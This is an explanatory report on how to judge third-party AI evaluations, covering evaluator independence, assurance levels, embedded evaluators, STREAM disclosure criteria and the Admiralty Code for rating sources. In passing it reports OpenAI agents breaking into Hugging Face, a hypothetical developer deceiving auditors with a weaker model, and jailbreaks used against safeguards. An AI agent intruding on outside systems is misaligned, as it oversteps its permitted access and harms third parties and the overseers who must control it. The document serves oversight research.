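Evaluators can be independent in their funding, access, choice of tests, right to publish and career ties. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways but not others, as METR's study of Anthropic shows.

METR took no fee, but it has acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, NPR reports. It depended entirely on Anthropic for access, since Anthropic invited it and supplied the data. It had more freedom in its analysis, although its main estimate relied on an index that Anthropic used. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also said that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's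 work harder to check. METR therefore reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic limited how much of the evidence was published.

Although METR received no fee, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time, as Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. METR has also disclosed that some people involved in another project had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such overlaps are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths.

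METR has criticized Anthropic despite its ties to the company. In a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, and criticized the small sample and framing of a staff survey. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found a later public risk report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. It is unclear from these examples whether an evaluator without those ties would have been harsher.

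Independent evaluations can also be unreliable if the test itself is flawed. CAIS didn't need anyone's permission to re-run SWE-Bench Pro, but its re-run included the benchmark's broken tasks.

### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the network. Under AEF-1, the company whose system is being tested must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest and have enough technical access to assess the characteristics it is testing. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

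Evaluators fill in a checklist that shows where their work met these conditions. The public knows from SecureBio's checklist for GPT-6 Astra that SecureBio had four days, a fifth of the suggested minimum. Readers can therefore treat a failure to find a dangerous ability as only weak evidence that the ability is absent. METR and Transluce have also used the standard.

Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist leaves large gaps. Its question about employment covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. The ban on control covers only the company under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking that clause, though the evaluator would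 have to disclose any stake the rival held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026 and in which Anthropic had invested in 2025. He notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over the firm.

His strongest case, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, partly supports the standard, because he cites METR's own disclosures for it. The checklist's employment question missed the conflict, but METR disclosed it anyway, and AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose conflicts. A question about employment in the past few years and pending offers would make such disclosure depend less on the evaluator's goodwill.

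### The AI Assurance Levels

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions but does not grade the depth of an evaluation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to do so. The levels apply to audits, in which outsiders verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Those claims may include capability scores.

| Level | What the auditors examine | Reliance on the company's word | Feasibility in January 2026 |
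|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | The peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less than at AAL-1 | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks than at AAL-2 | Less than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little enough to rule out major deception | Not yet feasible |

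Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general. Auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company only at AAL-4. Suppose a developer gives auditors at a lower level a weaker model than the one it plans to release. Auditors at AAL-1 could test the weaker model carefully and report an accurate score for the wrong system. At AAL-2, they might notice that the score conflicts with internal records or staff accounts, but a developer that also falsified the records could still mislead them. At AAL-3, the developer would have to keep the deception consistent across more systems and processes, which would be harder but might still be possible.

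An assurance level describes the depth of an audit, not its outcome. An AAL-2 audit can conclude that a company's safeguards are poor, and the conclusions of a shallower AAL-1 audit can be entirely correct. Audit conclusions also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to include the assumptions it depends on and to expire when those no longer hold, for example after the model changes.

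METR's study of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, including internal data and staff interviews, although Anthropic supplied the data. Contributors to the proposal include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if audits became routine. According to the paper, its listed authors do not necessarily agree with every claim.

### Whether access is worth much

Developers say that outsiders find things the company has missed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists three purposes of outside assessment: to confirm a developer's claims, to add an independent method and to supply missing expertise. When OpenAI announced its assessors, it said that access to internal evidence would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

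Some failures cannot be detected from outside the company. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model in internal use, and that tests of the model alone cannot reveal this. Although Apollo Research sells services in this field, its argument is sound.

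Access is necessary for good evidence but does not guarantee it. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction and raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. An evaluator with staff-level access can still run a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR how hard it is to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings of the test. The company may also ignore the findings. Apollo Research concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

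Even good evidence may not reach the public. METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data" at Anthropic, but readers could not examine most of the evidence METR found most useful. One partial remedy is to mark which conclusions depend on hidden material, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust, even though they cannot check them. METR tries to do this in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, where it also states that it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the hidden evidence out of its report.

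### Whether companies respond to the findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for evidence that companies act on what third-party evaluators report. It covers 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contain 1,120 distinct findings. It classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks.

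Under criteria fixed in advance, 179 findings counted as significant risks. For 154 of them (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed. A measure counted as a response only if it was a specific change, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the outside report. A developer that quietly blocked a jailbreak after reading a report would count as not having responded, as would one that announced the fix without saying what prompted it. Companies have some legitimate reasons for silence, since a detailed account of a repaired weakness can help attackers find similar ones. A company may also have fixed the problem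 before the outside report appeared.

A documented response can also mislead readers into thinking a problem has been fixed. OpenAI said publicly that it had dealt with the jailbreak AISI found in GPT-5.5, but AISI could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. The study measures whether the public can trace companies' responses, and the companies did poorly on that measure. Measuring how often they fix problems would require their internal records and a second test after each claimed repair. The study recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on oversight in fields such as food, drugs and transport. Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and to Charnock and colleagues' paper, both of which argue for deeper outside scrutiny.

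### Legal duties and company pledges

Most outside access still depends on the developer's agreement. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends that large developers engage third-party evaluators but does not require it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further, requiring signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code says that appropriate may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but does not spell out what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to three access levels of their own, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The matching is their interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

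California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but does not require them to use any. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluation, though Illinois's SB 315 may be an exception. The leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord the same month, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

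The companies made their most ambitious promises earlier that September. Anthropic said it would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, set out the conditions such arrangements would have to meet to be credible. It called for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which could rule out Accenture at Anthropic. Evaluators should also have the same access as highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff and protection from retaliation. Any redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests such as security and privacy.

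Anthropic has since partly met these conditions. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish described METR's heavily redacted study of the company's pace as separate from this programme. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic plans to sort outside evaluators into three levels, and that some will need its permission to publish.

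OpenAI's terms are narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a different area of work. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can confirm it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

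Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might reasonably deter someone who wanted to report a problem in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

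*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, proposes a more demanding model, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating serious concerns. With two reports in four months, Apollo Research's engagement would meet the quarterly target while it lasts, but it is too short to count as continuous assessment.

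## What a report has to disclose before its result can be graded

Evaluators inside a company can examine a test directly, but everyone else has to judge the result from the published report. If the report omits the harness, the number of attempts or the list of excluded questions, readers have little besides the tester's reputation on which to base a grade.

Take the fictional developer's score of 80% again. Suppose the developer gave the model several independent attempts at each question and counted any success. If the model has the same chance p of solving every question on one attempt, its score with k attempts is

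score = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a question counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a score of 80% means that chance is 80% with one attempt per question, 55% with two and 28% with five. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the model's average success rate on a single attempt would be somewhat higher than the last two figures. But a reader who doesn't know how many attempts were allowed can't tell a model that usually succeeds on a single attempt from one that may usually fail. The developer's record of honesty doesn't help, because the 80% would be truthful in all three cases.

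### The STREAM criteria

The most detailed list of what a developer should disclose covers only benchmark tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it as a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the report has to state |
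|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, the scores that would show the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and limits |
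| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people performed and under what conditions, or why there is no human score and what to compare the model with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

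Some criteria are alternatives, so a single test rarely has to meet all 28. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20. If a language model grades written answers instead, the number rises to 23.

The standard requires a report to state which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, which reports often omit. In one of its invented examples, science students score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores below 60% very probably lacks expert skill, because answering the questions is easier than doing the laboratory work. A model that scores above 60% may or may not have that skill and needs further tests. The developer also has to disclose whether it set the threshold before seeing the scores, because otherwise readers cannot rule out that it raised the threshold after the model passed it.

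The interpretation group covers the step from scores to a claim about risk. Developers have to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, and how they expect the model's performance to improve over the next three to six months as users find better ways to prompt it. The International Network's July 2026 guide for evaluators excludes the interpretation of results, so a tester could follow it fully and still give readers no reason to accept the conclusion drawn from the score.

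Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a further requirement for full credit. A report earns one point if it includes the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it includes only the minimum, and otherwise nothing. For the margin of error, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A report that gives only the number of runs therefore earns nothing on this criterion.

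Information counts only if it appears in the model report. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline if the scores appear only in the benchmark's original paper. This rule saves readers from assembling the evidence from several documents, though it seems harsh.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies the criteria, but they give half points for partial efforts. The criteria all carry equal weight, although some matter much more than others for a given purpose. For example, an outsider needs to know the model version to re-run a test, but not how many days the safety team had to consider the results. Readers should therefore check which criteria a report missed before they look at its total score.

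### Details too hazardous to publish

STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. It has a third party attest to other sensitive details.

A developer might use unpublished jailbreaks to test what its model can do without safeguards. It could receive credit for the details without publishing them if it gave them to an independent body, such as AISI, stated in its report that it had done so, and included a statement from that body about the material. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests the same route for elicitation methods that developers withhold because of their commercial value.

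Attestation lets readers rely on an outside body instead of the developer, so it is only as reliable as that body is independent and careful. A statement that AISI received the jailbreaks shows only that they exist. To support the score, the attestation should say that AISI considered them a serious attempt to defeat the safeguards. It should also name the model version, since developers can change the safeguards after the outside body has seen them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

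### How three model reports scored

Three of STREAM's authors used the standard to score OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed.

For most tests, two of the three scorers worked separately and recorded the passages behind each judgement. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary. Only one person made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The scorers also sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. They concede that the work required some subjective judgement. They had also helped write the criteria, so their agreement does not show that other people would apply them the same way.

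| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Highest count for any test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Highest count for any test | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| All three combined | Best practice on each criterion | 16 of 23 | 70% |

The last row takes the best treatment of each criterion from any test in any of the reports, so it could not have been lower than the best single result on the same criteria. Even in this composite, the developers fully met only eight of the 23 criteria. The gap between the composite and the individual tests still shows that developers often left out kinds of detail that they or a competitor had published elsewhere. For example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test, while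 OpenAI and Anthropic gave none for their versions of it, an omission that secrecy is unlikely to explain.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. No developer gave a sample question from its tests, and none said specifically what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

Such omissions can change how a reader understands a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the scorers added published results for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of one, so that comparison overstates how well Gemini did against them. This is why STREAM requires details of how people took the test as well as their scores.

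Anthropic disclosed that its private test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. A reader can calculate from that number that a score of 50% would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. But without a sample question, the reader cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps.

These counts describe reports from 2025, and newer reports may be better. The scorers had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. The gaps that Reuel and colleagues found in developers' reports in 2026 are less encouraging, but they concern benchmarks in general, so they do not show whether chemical and biological reporting has improved.

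### Papers about old models and conclusions about "AI"

Much of the published evidence on what AI can do in medicine, law and education comes from academic papers, which STREAM does not cover. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for them called VERSIO-AI. Many of its items resemble STREAM's, but it adds the test dates, the reason for choosing one model over a stronger one from the same family, and a "declared capability frame", which states whether the paper is about the best AI available, the systems in ordinary use or one particular class of model.

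The paper proposes that journals reject a submission without review if it omits the exact model version, the capability frame or, where relevant, whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Authors could usually supply all three in about two sentences. However, in a separate specification of the checklist, the items required to avoid automatic rejection are the model version and the test date. The paper acknowledges that the two rules conflict, so journals do not yet have a single rule to adopt.

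The evidence for the checklist comes from an audit of 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For the 12,668 papers with enough information, the audit compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4.5.

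The size of that gap depends heavily on when the models were tested, and only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the audit examined gave a test date. For the rest, the audit assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the assumed delay is a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, and if there was no delay, it rises to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that disclosed a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusual, since medical researchers disclosed dates far more often than coding researchers. The evidence that papers tend to test weaker models is strong, but the typical gap could be a third of the headline figure.

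The audit also estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). In the paper's hypothetical example, researchers test GPT-4o mini with a simple prompt, no tools and no reasoning mode, and conclude that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract cannot tell that the finding concerns a small, older model in a basic set-up. Even in the full text, only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode disclosed whether it was on.

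Readers lack a reason to extend the finding from the model tested to the models they might use. The papers' conclusions may still be true, since the audit did not re-run any tests and a stronger model might fail at the same task.

The audit discloses enough for readers to grade it. A language model extracted the data, and two people coded a sample to check it. The researchers planned to stop if the two coders' agreement on which model a paper mainly tested fell below 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.68, but they went ahead because the check they ran had measured something easier. They later replaced the coders' choice with a fixed rule. When they tried alternative rules on the full sample, the median gap ranged from 10.45 to 14.01 points, so this fault probably matters less than the missing dates.

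### The circumstances of the test, and trials with people

Other formats add information about the circumstances of the test. Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025. McCaslin and colleagues describe them as a way to report the evaluators' resources, such as computing power and access to data, and any independent review of their work. A reader could learn from an Audit Card, for example, that the evaluators had only four days or could not examine the training data. Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards bring together results from different publishers and show which details are missing. They can help readers compare many results, but they cannot supply details that nobody published.

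Reports of randomised trials need to disclose still more, because these trials test people as well as models. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use an AI system and compare their performance with that of participants who don't use it. STREAM offers only preliminary advice on such trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for them, based on five principles. Four of these concern whether the trial measured the intended skill, whether access to AI caused the difference, whether the result applies to other people and settings, and whether the statistics support it.

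Some threats to a trial's validity are specific to AI. If people in the control group secretly use a chatbot, the trial may find no benefit even when the system helps a great deal. If the developer updates the model halfway through, the result reflects a mixture of two systems. Readers can take these problems into account only if the researchers checked for them and reported what they found.

The fifth principle is that outsiders should be able to see what the researchers did, repeat the analysis and judge its credibility. The paper cites evidence from other fields. In the social and behavioural sciences, only about a third of reanalyses closely matched the original results. In fields that require researchers to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contained non-trivial coding errors. AI trials may have different error rates, but the researchers who run them face many of the same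 choices, along with extra ones about models and prompts.

For each principle, the paper explains what a study that meets it can and cannot conclude, and suggests wording. It also requires a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new causal claims. The same reasoning suggests that researchers should make stronger claims only when outsiders can check more of the work. A team can reasonably claim a specific effect for the model and people it tested if it publishes its data, code, prompts and original plan. If it publishes only a summary of an equally good trial, it should describe the result as provisional, because readers cannot tell whether the trial was good.

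### When disclosure and accuracy come apart

A complete report can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer can meet the standard with a badly flawed test. The results of disclosed quality checks can also be wrong. Anyone who graded FrontierMath on Epoch AI's first estimate of its error rate would have been too confident in the benchmark.

Accurate disclosure can also leave readers with the wrong impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, and stated that the models had to choose one answer per question. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of problem. SecureBio, which created the test, later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1 on the harder version it recommends. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation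 after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have warned readers about the difference.

A report that omits details can still give an accurate score. On GPQA Diamond, developers' scores mostly matched Epoch AI's, even though testers often leave out the prompt and temperature. A label should therefore distinguish scores that are hard to grade because details are missing from scores that are false.

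Developers can also satisfy a checklist's wording without serving its purpose. To prevent this, STREAM replaces vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But several criteria still give full credit to a developer that skips a step and explains why. A developer could use a language model to grade the answers without checking its grades, test under only one set of conditions, make no attempt to get past the safeguards, and still earn full marks on those points by briefly explaining each choice. An attentive reader would notice these weaknesses, but someone who saw only the total score would not.

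Even a careful scorer can miss some omissions. STREAM requires developers to disclose certain facts only where they apply, such as a change to a benchmark's recommended scoring method. If a developer doesn't report such a change, an outsider would usually have no reason to deduct a point, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that such failures may not affect the score. Finding them requires re-running the evaluation or having access to the company's records, which auditors would have at the higher AI Assurance Levels. A "verified" mark can therefore add assurance to a high disclosure score, provided that whoever awarded it examined more than the report.

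## Rating the source and the claim separately: the Admiralty Code

Even when a report omits most details of a test, readers can still consider the publisher's record and how well the claim fits with other evidence. Intelligence services have graded these two things separately for about eighty years. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO and the US Army later adopted it. Under the Admiralty Code, a rater gives the source a letter from A to F and the claim a number from 1 to 6. A rating of B2 means that the source is usually reliable and the claim is probably true.

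### The two scales

The wording has varied over the years. The definitions below paraphrase a 2003 NATO standard, STANAG 2511, which Valentina Dragos posted on a working group's forum.

| Letter | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | The source is tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | The source has been right in the past, but some doubt remains in the particular case |
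| C | Fairly reliable | Raters have used the source occasionally and have some confidence in it |
| D | Not usually reliable | The source has been wrong more often than right |
| E | Unreliable | The source has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Nobody has used the source before |

| Number | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | The same information has certainly come from a different source |
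| 2 | Probably true | The sources may not be independent, but earlier reports are good enough to make the claim likely |
| 3 | Possibly true | Confirmation is too thin for a higher grade, but the claim fits the known behaviour of its subject |
| 4 | Doubtful | The claim tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | The claim contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from known behaviour |
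| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare the claim with |

F and 6 mean that the rater has no basis for judging the source or the claim, respectively. A first-time informant may turn out to be excellent, and a claim about something nobody has studied may be true. But because F and 6 come last, readers can easily mistake them for grades worse than E and 5.

Some evidence suggests that trained officers make this mistake. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains, who were about to finish a course for intelligence officers, how likely a report with a given letter was to carry each of the numbers. Ten captains treated the two scales as unrelated. The other 27 expected a report from an F source to get a 4 or 5 about 40% of the time, and a 1 or 2 only 20% of the time. Unfamiliar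 sources may well be less accurate than established ones, but an F rating doesn't indicate that they are.

### From a score to a code and back

Suppose the fictional developer that announced a score of 80% has a good record. Outsiders have re-run ten of its earlier evaluations, and all ten scores matched. Nobody has re-run the new one.

A rater at a research institute starts with the company. Its record is good, but it benefits from a high score, so some doubt remains and the rater chooses B. The rater then judges the claim without considering who made it. The claim cannot be a 1 because no one has measured the score independently. The company's previous model scored 74% on the same benchmark and two rival models scored 78% and 81%, so the new score is in line with what similar models can do. That is enough for a 3 but, in this rater's view, too little for a 2, so the code is B3.

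The rater attaches the code to the claim and passes both on, often to someone who has seen none of the evidence. That reader has to turn a code such as B3 back into a degree of belief. When Samet asked his captains how likely an enemy attack was if a B3 report predicted it, their average answer was 67%. Every reader of a code has to make this kind of judgement, though the 67% figure itself has no bearing on AI scores.

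New evidence can change one grade without changing the other. If an independent laboratory re-runs the test and gets 79%, the code becomes B1. If it gets 65%, the number changes to 4 or 5, and the letter stays B unless the developer turns out to be at fault. If the benchmark had been so unusual that no other score was comparable, the original code would have been B6. If a start-up with no track record had announced the same 80%, the code would have been F3.

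NATO's rule that raters must judge the two grades independently helps to prevent double counting. The effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more often the evidence accompanies true claims than false ones. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and the developer's record has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. But if the rater has already improved the claim's credibility number because of that record, and the reader raises the estimate again on seeing the source's B for reliability, the same record is counted twice and the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%.

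### How raters use the scales

In practice, raters seldom grade the source and the claim independently. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace examined 695 ratings that US Army intelligence staff gave during field exercises. According to Icard's *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), 608 of them (87%) paired a letter and number of the same rank, such as A1, B2 or C3, and raters never used 21 of the 36 possible codes. Samet adds that fewer than half of the exercise reports had ratings at all.

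Even careful raters would often give matching grades, because good sources tend to supply true information. But 518 of the ratings were B2. Anyone who guessed B2 without looking at a report would have matched the rater three times out of four, so the code added very little to most reports. Only about half of the 177 other ratings had matching grades, so most of the clustering came from the raters' habit of choosing B2.

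*Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) suggests that B2 is popular because raters may have to answer for their grades, and a B2 presents the information as valuable without making the rater look overconfident or uncritical.

Baker and Mace later compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with the instructors' answers. According to Samet, the officers differed from the instructors on the letter about 15% of the time and on the number about 49%. A flow diagram that broke the decision into simple steps did not improve their ratings. The number is probably harder to assign because the rater has to know what other evidence exists and whether it is independent.

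### How readers interpret the codes

Samet also tested how people read codes that someone else has assigned. He gave the captains 100 pairs of reports, each pair predicting attacks on two different camps, and asked which attack was more likely. In each pair, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, as with A3 and C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72% of the time, and 78% when they repeated the task two weeks later.

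The captains' probability estimates followed the same pattern. On average, they gave a 75% chance to an attack predicted by an E1 report (unreliable source, confirmed claim) and 38% to one predicted by an A5 report (completely reliable source, improbable claim). They largely agreed on how to rank the codes but not on the probability each one implied, and their estimates for "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%.

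Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a further check by Samet, who compared the captains' choices with the probabilities they had assigned. A captain who chose C1 over A3, for example, should also have given C1 the higher probability. In a third of the cases the two probabilities were equal or in the wrong order, and the great majority of captains contradicted themselves at least once.

Kelly and colleagues ran two experiments, with larger samples than some of the earlier work. The first had 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), and 62% of the analysts already knew the scales. The second had 175 members of the public in Canada and the US. Participants read the definitions and had to show that they could tell higher grades from lower ones. Each then rated six codes: A1, A5, E1 and E5, plus either the pair A3 and C1 or the pair C5 and E3.

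For each code, participants used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice, except the one about trustworthiness, so that the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were.

Both grades had large effects. Kelly and colleagues report these as generalized eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1 and compares the variation due to a factor with the variation among participants. It was 0.51 for the letter and 0.48 for the number among analysts, and 0.27 and 0.26 among the public. The two grades counted about equally in both groups, but for the public the codes mattered less relative to the differences between people.

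Samet had found that the number mattered far more than the letter. He gave participants a realistic scenario, and Kelly and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference, since their own participants had none. Samet also asked about the likelihood of an event rather than the quality of the information.

In the newer experiments, a good credibility number raised people's ratings more when the source also had a good reliability letter. Readers therefore seem to discount confirmed information if it first came from a poorly rated source. This is hard to justify when the confirmation is independent. If three laboratories obtain the same score as a developer with a bad record, the developer's record should hardly matter.

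Analysts judged E1 information more accurate than A5 information but less trustworthy, although they were asked about the information and not its source. They rated information from the better source as more trustworthy in all three pairs of conflicting codes, and the public did so in two of the three.

The result for accuracy is weaker. It appeared in only one pair and only among analysts (p = 0.024). Kelly and colleagues made twelve comparisons, testing three pairs on four questions, so one p-value that low could easily arise by chance. The firmer finding suggests that a label containing the word "trustworthy" may lead readers to think more about who published a score and less about whether anyone has confirmed it.

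The experiments also cast doubt on a 2023 finding by Mandel and colleagues that people rated codes with conflicting grades, such as A5, less consistently than codes with matching ones, such as A1. The scoring method used in 2023 did not allow for the fact that people place A1 and E5 near the ends of the scale, where two answers have little room to differ. With a new scoring method, Kelly and colleagues found the smallest errors for codes in between, such as A3 and C1. Among analysts, the matching codes had the largest errors. The original pattern also disappeared from the 2023 data when the team applied the new method to it.

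The question is still open because the new method slightly penalises answers near the ends of the scale, so it may be biased in the opposite direction. A fairer test compares C3, whose grades match, with A5 and E1, since people place all three nearer the middle. In the 2023 data, people were more consistent on C3 than on A5 or E1, but only the difference from E1 was statistically significant.

All of these results come from participants who saw only the codes, with no report, named source or other evidence, so they had little else to judge by. The large effects show that people understand which grades are better, but not how much weight a busy official would give to a small "B3" beside a chart, a familiar company's name and an impressive score.

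### Source ratings in everyday use

Much better evidence on everyday use comes from news. NewsGuard is a browser extension that puts a coloured shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. The shield is green for reliable outlets and red for unreliable ones, and users can click on it for an explanation. Like the letter half of the Admiralty Code, the shield grades the outlet rather than the story.

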